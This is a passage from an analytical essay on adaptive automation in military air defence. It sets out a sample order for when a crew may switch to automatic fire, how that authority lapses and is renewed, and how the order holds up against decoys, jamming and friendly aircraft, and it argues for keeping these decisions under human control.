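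O'Hara and Higgins found that operators generally prefer to change the level of automation themselves and are less surprised by the change when they do. But this gives them another task when they are already busy, and some decide not to do it. Making the change is still usually less work than it saves. If turning the battery's switch takes five seconds and each approval takes ten, an operator with eight tracks to approve spends five seconds to save 80.

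A mode change made by the system takes no effort from people, but it can distract or disorient them, and their performance may dip for a while. People are also bad at monitoring mode changes and often don't know that one has happened, most of all in systems with many modes. A crew that thinks its battery is in manual mode when it isn't could repeat the mistake that Hawley attributes to the tactical director in 2003.

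A system that waits for the operator's performance to fall before changing the level of automation acts only after the trouble has started. Physical signs such as heart rate might give earlier warning, but they can rise and fall quickly. In *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, Vogl (2026) cites an experiment in which heart-rate triggers moved work between person and machine more often than performance triggers did. Vogl notes that more frequent changes aren't necessarily better.

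Adaptive automation seems to help on average. *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson's meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, reports that it reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. O'Hara and Higgins are more cautious about the experiments they reviewed. Some of these compared adaptive automation only with fully manual work, which can't show whether people did better because the level of automation changed or simply because a machine was helping them.

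In war, another reason to let a person decide when to raise the level of automation is that any trigger based on the attack gives the enemy some control over the mode. If a battery switched to automatic fire at eight tracks, the enemy could cause the switch by sending eight drones.

### One order for one base

Suppose the commander of an air base under drone and missile attack signs this order:

> The crew may start automatic fire when eight or more hostile tracks are in the eastern sector. The crew must end it once the count has stayed at three or fewer for ten minutes. Automatic fire covers only uncrewed targets in that sector. This authority lapses after two hours unless Major Lind renews it. The crew logs every change of mode and every shot.

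The officer and the numbers are invented, but the eight comes from the same calculation as the earlier time budgets. If low-flying jet drones appear on radar at 15 km and fly at 150 metres per second, they arrive in 100 seconds. The interceptor needs 20 seconds, which leaves 80, or enough for eight approvals at ten seconds each. An operator with eight tracks can therefore approve every shot but has no time to recheck any track. With three tracks, approvals take 30 seconds, leaving 50 seconds to repeat an identification query or call another unit.

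The entry and exit numbers differ because a count near a single threshold would keep changing the mode. If eight were the only threshold, a count that went 7, 8, 7, 9, 6, 8, 5 minute by minute would change the mode six times. Under the order, automatic fire starts once and stays on. O'Hara and Higgins compare the problem to a "chattering" alarm, which goes on and off as a reading drifts around its set point. They found no research on how long a level should last, so the ten minutes is only a guess about the gap between waves of drones.

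This stability means more time on automatic fire. Suppose the count stays at eight or more for six minutes, drops to between four and seven for 20 minutes, and then falls to three or fewer. Automatic fire could run for 36 minutes, although one operator could have handled the last 30. The order lets the crew end it sooner.

The limits on targets and area rest on an argument like the one in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings such as structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground. Airspace is plausibly the easier setting, but the Tornado was flying a published route when Patriot's software classified it as a missile. Limiting automatic fire to uncrewed targets protects pilots only if the software labels their aircraft correctly. Limiting it to the eastern sector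 also protects friendly jets that stay outside that sector, even if the software mislabels them.

Air-defence units already use weapon control orders that a commander can change by radio. In US practice, "weapons free" lets a crew fire at anything it hasn't identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. These orders govern what a crew may shoot at but not how much of the decision the machine makes, so the base also needs orders that set the level of automation.

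Because the order lapses after two hours, automatic fire stops unless someone decides that it should continue. An open-ended order would stay in force until someone noticed that the base no longer needed it. The decision to renew falls to Major Lind, who is outside the crew. The crew are busy and have the most to fear from a missile they let through. Renewal could still become a habit, because a week of continuous attacks would require 84 of these decisions. To guard against that, the commander could require a higher headquarters to make every fourth one.

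The log should also record how long each approval takes in manual mode, because a crew that approves each launch in two seconds would obey the order to switch back without really returning to a lower level of automation.

Vogl argues that a policy for changing automation levels should specify when a change begins, how long it lasts, when it ends and how people can override it. His framework is conceptual and untested. The order covers the first three points and relies on the operator's halt control for the fourth.

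The threshold of eight also excludes a single missile at 900 metres per second, even though such a missile arrives too fast for a ten-second approval. The commander would need a second entry condition, such as the detection of any missile that will arrive before an operator could approve a shot.

### Four tests of the order

Suppose twelve drones are approaching when the two-hour authority for automatic fire ends. If the battery returns to manual approval, one operator can deal with eight and the other four get through. Major Lind should decide whether to extend the authority at least 15 minutes before it lapses, and the order should name a second officer to decide if she is dead or out of reach. Extending the authority automatically for as long as an attack lasts would prevent the lapse, but then nobody would have to review the longest periods of automatic fire. If neither officer answers,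 letting the battery keep firing automatically at only the tracks already on the screen seems a reasonable compromise.

The crew will also be tired by then. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, software prevented conflicts between aircraft by itself, and for the rest it only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict. In both groups, the software missed six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version were slower to resolve the missed conflicts, and students in both groups resolved fewer of them after reporting more workload or fatigue than usual. If the base has a rested crew, that crew should take over before the return to manual fire.

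**A link fails.** Jamming may cut the radio link to Major Lind. If the authority for higher automation ended when contact was lost, the enemy could force the base back to manual fire by jamming, but if it were extended automatically, jamming would remove the time limit. The order could avoid both problems by letting the senior officer on the base renew the authority once. A break between the operator and a launcher is more serious because the crew can't stop that launcher, so it should cease fire by default. Buried cables make such a break less likely, and if launchers are on separate cables, the others can keep firing when one cable fails.

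**The enemy causes a false alarm.** Eight decoys are enough to meet the entry condition, and four more every nine minutes would then prevent the count from staying at three or fewer for ten minutes. About 60 decoys could keep the conditions for automatic fire in place for the full two hours. During that time the battery would use up interceptors and endanger any friendly aircraft that strayed into the sector. The crew can refuse to start automatic fire, or end it early, if it recognises the decoys. If it can't tell them from armed drones, it needs another limit, such as a rule that after 20 shots someone must decide whether to continue.

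**A friendly aircraft enters the sector.** A damaged jet is coming home from the east with no working radio or identification equipment. The crew can halt fire if they know its pilot is overdue or if a neighbouring radar is tracking the jet. A buffer outside the sector would give them more time to do so. A jet at 250 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cross a 5 km strip, which is long enough to press a halt button but leaves little time to discuss it. If nobody knows about the jet, its survival depends on the software's label. Friendly drones need a separate exclusion because the order as written allows the battery to shoot down uncrewed aircraft that the software labels hostile.

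### Preparing to fight at the lower level

Drills in manual fire are the obvious remedy for the loss of skill described earlier. O'Hara and Higgins suggest that working at several levels of automation may itself help people detect failures and recover from them, but they found very little research on this.

Hawley's experience shows that drills can fall short. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's labels. Similar mistakes still happened in later software tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Operators also moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. A good drill would therefore include attacks the crew has never seen, and the Army would have to keep operators in the job long enough to benefit from the training.

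Manual fire requires more staff too. If one operator can approve eight launches, twelve drones require two operators. Staffing the second seat around the clock in 12-hour shifts takes at least two more people, who also need practice. A headquarters that has moved 15 of its 20 reviewers elsewhere could call them back one day a month to test whether the old process still works.

The crew then has to rehearse switching back to manual control. Vogl and colleagues recommend that a system give ample warning before it hands back control, with clear signals about when and why. The F/A-18 shootdown suggests a fixed sequence for Patriot, in which the crew puts the battery in manual mode and a second person reads the mode aloud from the display before anyone readies the launchers. A base with several launchers could return them to manual one at a time and pause if the crew began to struggle.

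The display doesn't need a setting for how much information it shows. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, but that letting them choose how much information to see works no better than a fixed level.

After the crisis, someone has to examine the log and decide whether the authority should continue. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes after-action reports on where AI choices worked or failed, and independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. The War on the Rocks commentary adds that investigators of the 2021 Kabul strike could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. That reconstruction would be impossible if software had chosen the target in a way nobody could follow. A board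 that studied only failures would overlook the attacks that automatic fire stopped, so it should also examine a sample of ordinary engagements and ask how often an operator could have handled them.

### Lessons from trading halts

American stock exchanges adopted automatic market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

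Even a very short pause can help. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes. During the plunge, a safeguard at a futures exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then recovered.

China's version of the trading halt failed quickly. In January 2016 the country introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The two limits were so close together that traders had reason to sell before the second one ended trading. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night. Economists still disagree about how much halts help, because they can't observe how the same crash would have gone without one.

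The Chinese case is a reason to set the base's entry and exit numbers far apart. It also shows that people who know about a limit act before it is reached. An enemy who learned that the authority lapsed after two hours could send the heaviest wave at that moment, so the base should keep the numbers secret and vary them.

Unlike a trading halt, which stops both buyers and sellers, a pause in automatic fire restrains only the defender.

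### Agreements between rivals

A state that limits its own automation takes a risk if its rival accepts no limits. The risk is greater in attack than in air defence, where the need for automatic fire doesn't depend on the rival's software.

The ability to automate again quickly can make restraint safer. In the earlier assurance game, a state did better by holding back if it thought the chance of its rival doing the same was above one half. Holding back alone scored 1. If the state could detect cheating and automate again before it suffered much harm, that score might rise to 1.5, and holding back would be the better choice at any chance above one third. But the rival can also automate again quickly, which makes its promise to hold back less reliable.

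Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin made such a promise in 1994, when they agreed to stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify that the other had complied, and either could have restored the old targets within minutes. The agreement may have improved relations, but it would have done little to slow an attack.

Agreements about events that the other side can see are more promising, because each side can check whether the other is complying. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Similar notice of large drone exercises near a border would make eight harmless tracks less likely to trigger automatic fire in a crisis.

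The War on the Rocks commentary calls for allies to agree, before they fully integrate AI into targeting, on which judgments should stay human. Such an agreement should be easier to negotiate, and it would help allied forces that share airspace, but it wouldn't restrain an enemy.

### What has anyone tested?

The evidence for these measures is uneven:

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Operator's halt control | In service on Patriot and Aegis, but it helps only if the operator spots the error in time |
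| Change of level by the operator or the system | Simulator experiments, mostly with students |
| Different entry and exit numbers | A common engineering method, with little research on where to set them for people supervising automation |
| Limits on sector and target | Familiar in air defence, but dependent on correct labels and on pilots staying clear |
| Expiry and renewal of automatic fire | A proposal, though time limits are common in emergency laws |
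| Manual drills and rehearsed returns to manual fire | Griffiths and colleagues' experiment supports the need, but doesn't test the remedy |
| Independent boards for every AI-related failure | A proposal |
| Agreements between rivals | In use for naval incidents and missile tests, but only proposed for automated air defence |

Even the tested measures may work differently in combination. An experiment on mode changes doesn't show how a crew would handle a change while also watching a two-hour clock and waiting for Major Lind to answer.

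### Do limits cost lives under attack?

Time limits on the authority to use higher automation can cause deaths. Suppose that once every 100 days the authority lapses during an attack, and the drones that get through kill ten people. The limit then causes an average of one death every ten days.

Without a limit, the battery might stay on automatic fire day and night, with perhaps one chance in 1,000 each day of shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft. If only two-seat military jets fly nearby, that is an average of one death every 500 days, and the limit leads to many more deaths than it prevents. If airliners carrying 150 people fly nearby, the average is 75 deaths every 500 days, and the limit prevents more deaths than it leads to.

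Better renewal would reduce the number of deaths the time limit causes. If early decisions and a second named officer cut lapses during attacks to one every 1,000 days, the limit would cause an average of one death every 100 days. That would make it clearly worth having when airliners are nearby. When only military jets are nearby, it would still cause more deaths than it prevents, unless shooting one down could start or widen a war.

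Authority to use higher automation can reasonably last 12 hours or longer at a base in closed airspace that is under daily attack in a major war. There is a good case for limiting it to two hours or less at a base near a border in a crisis, with civilian flights overhead and a rival's patrols close by.
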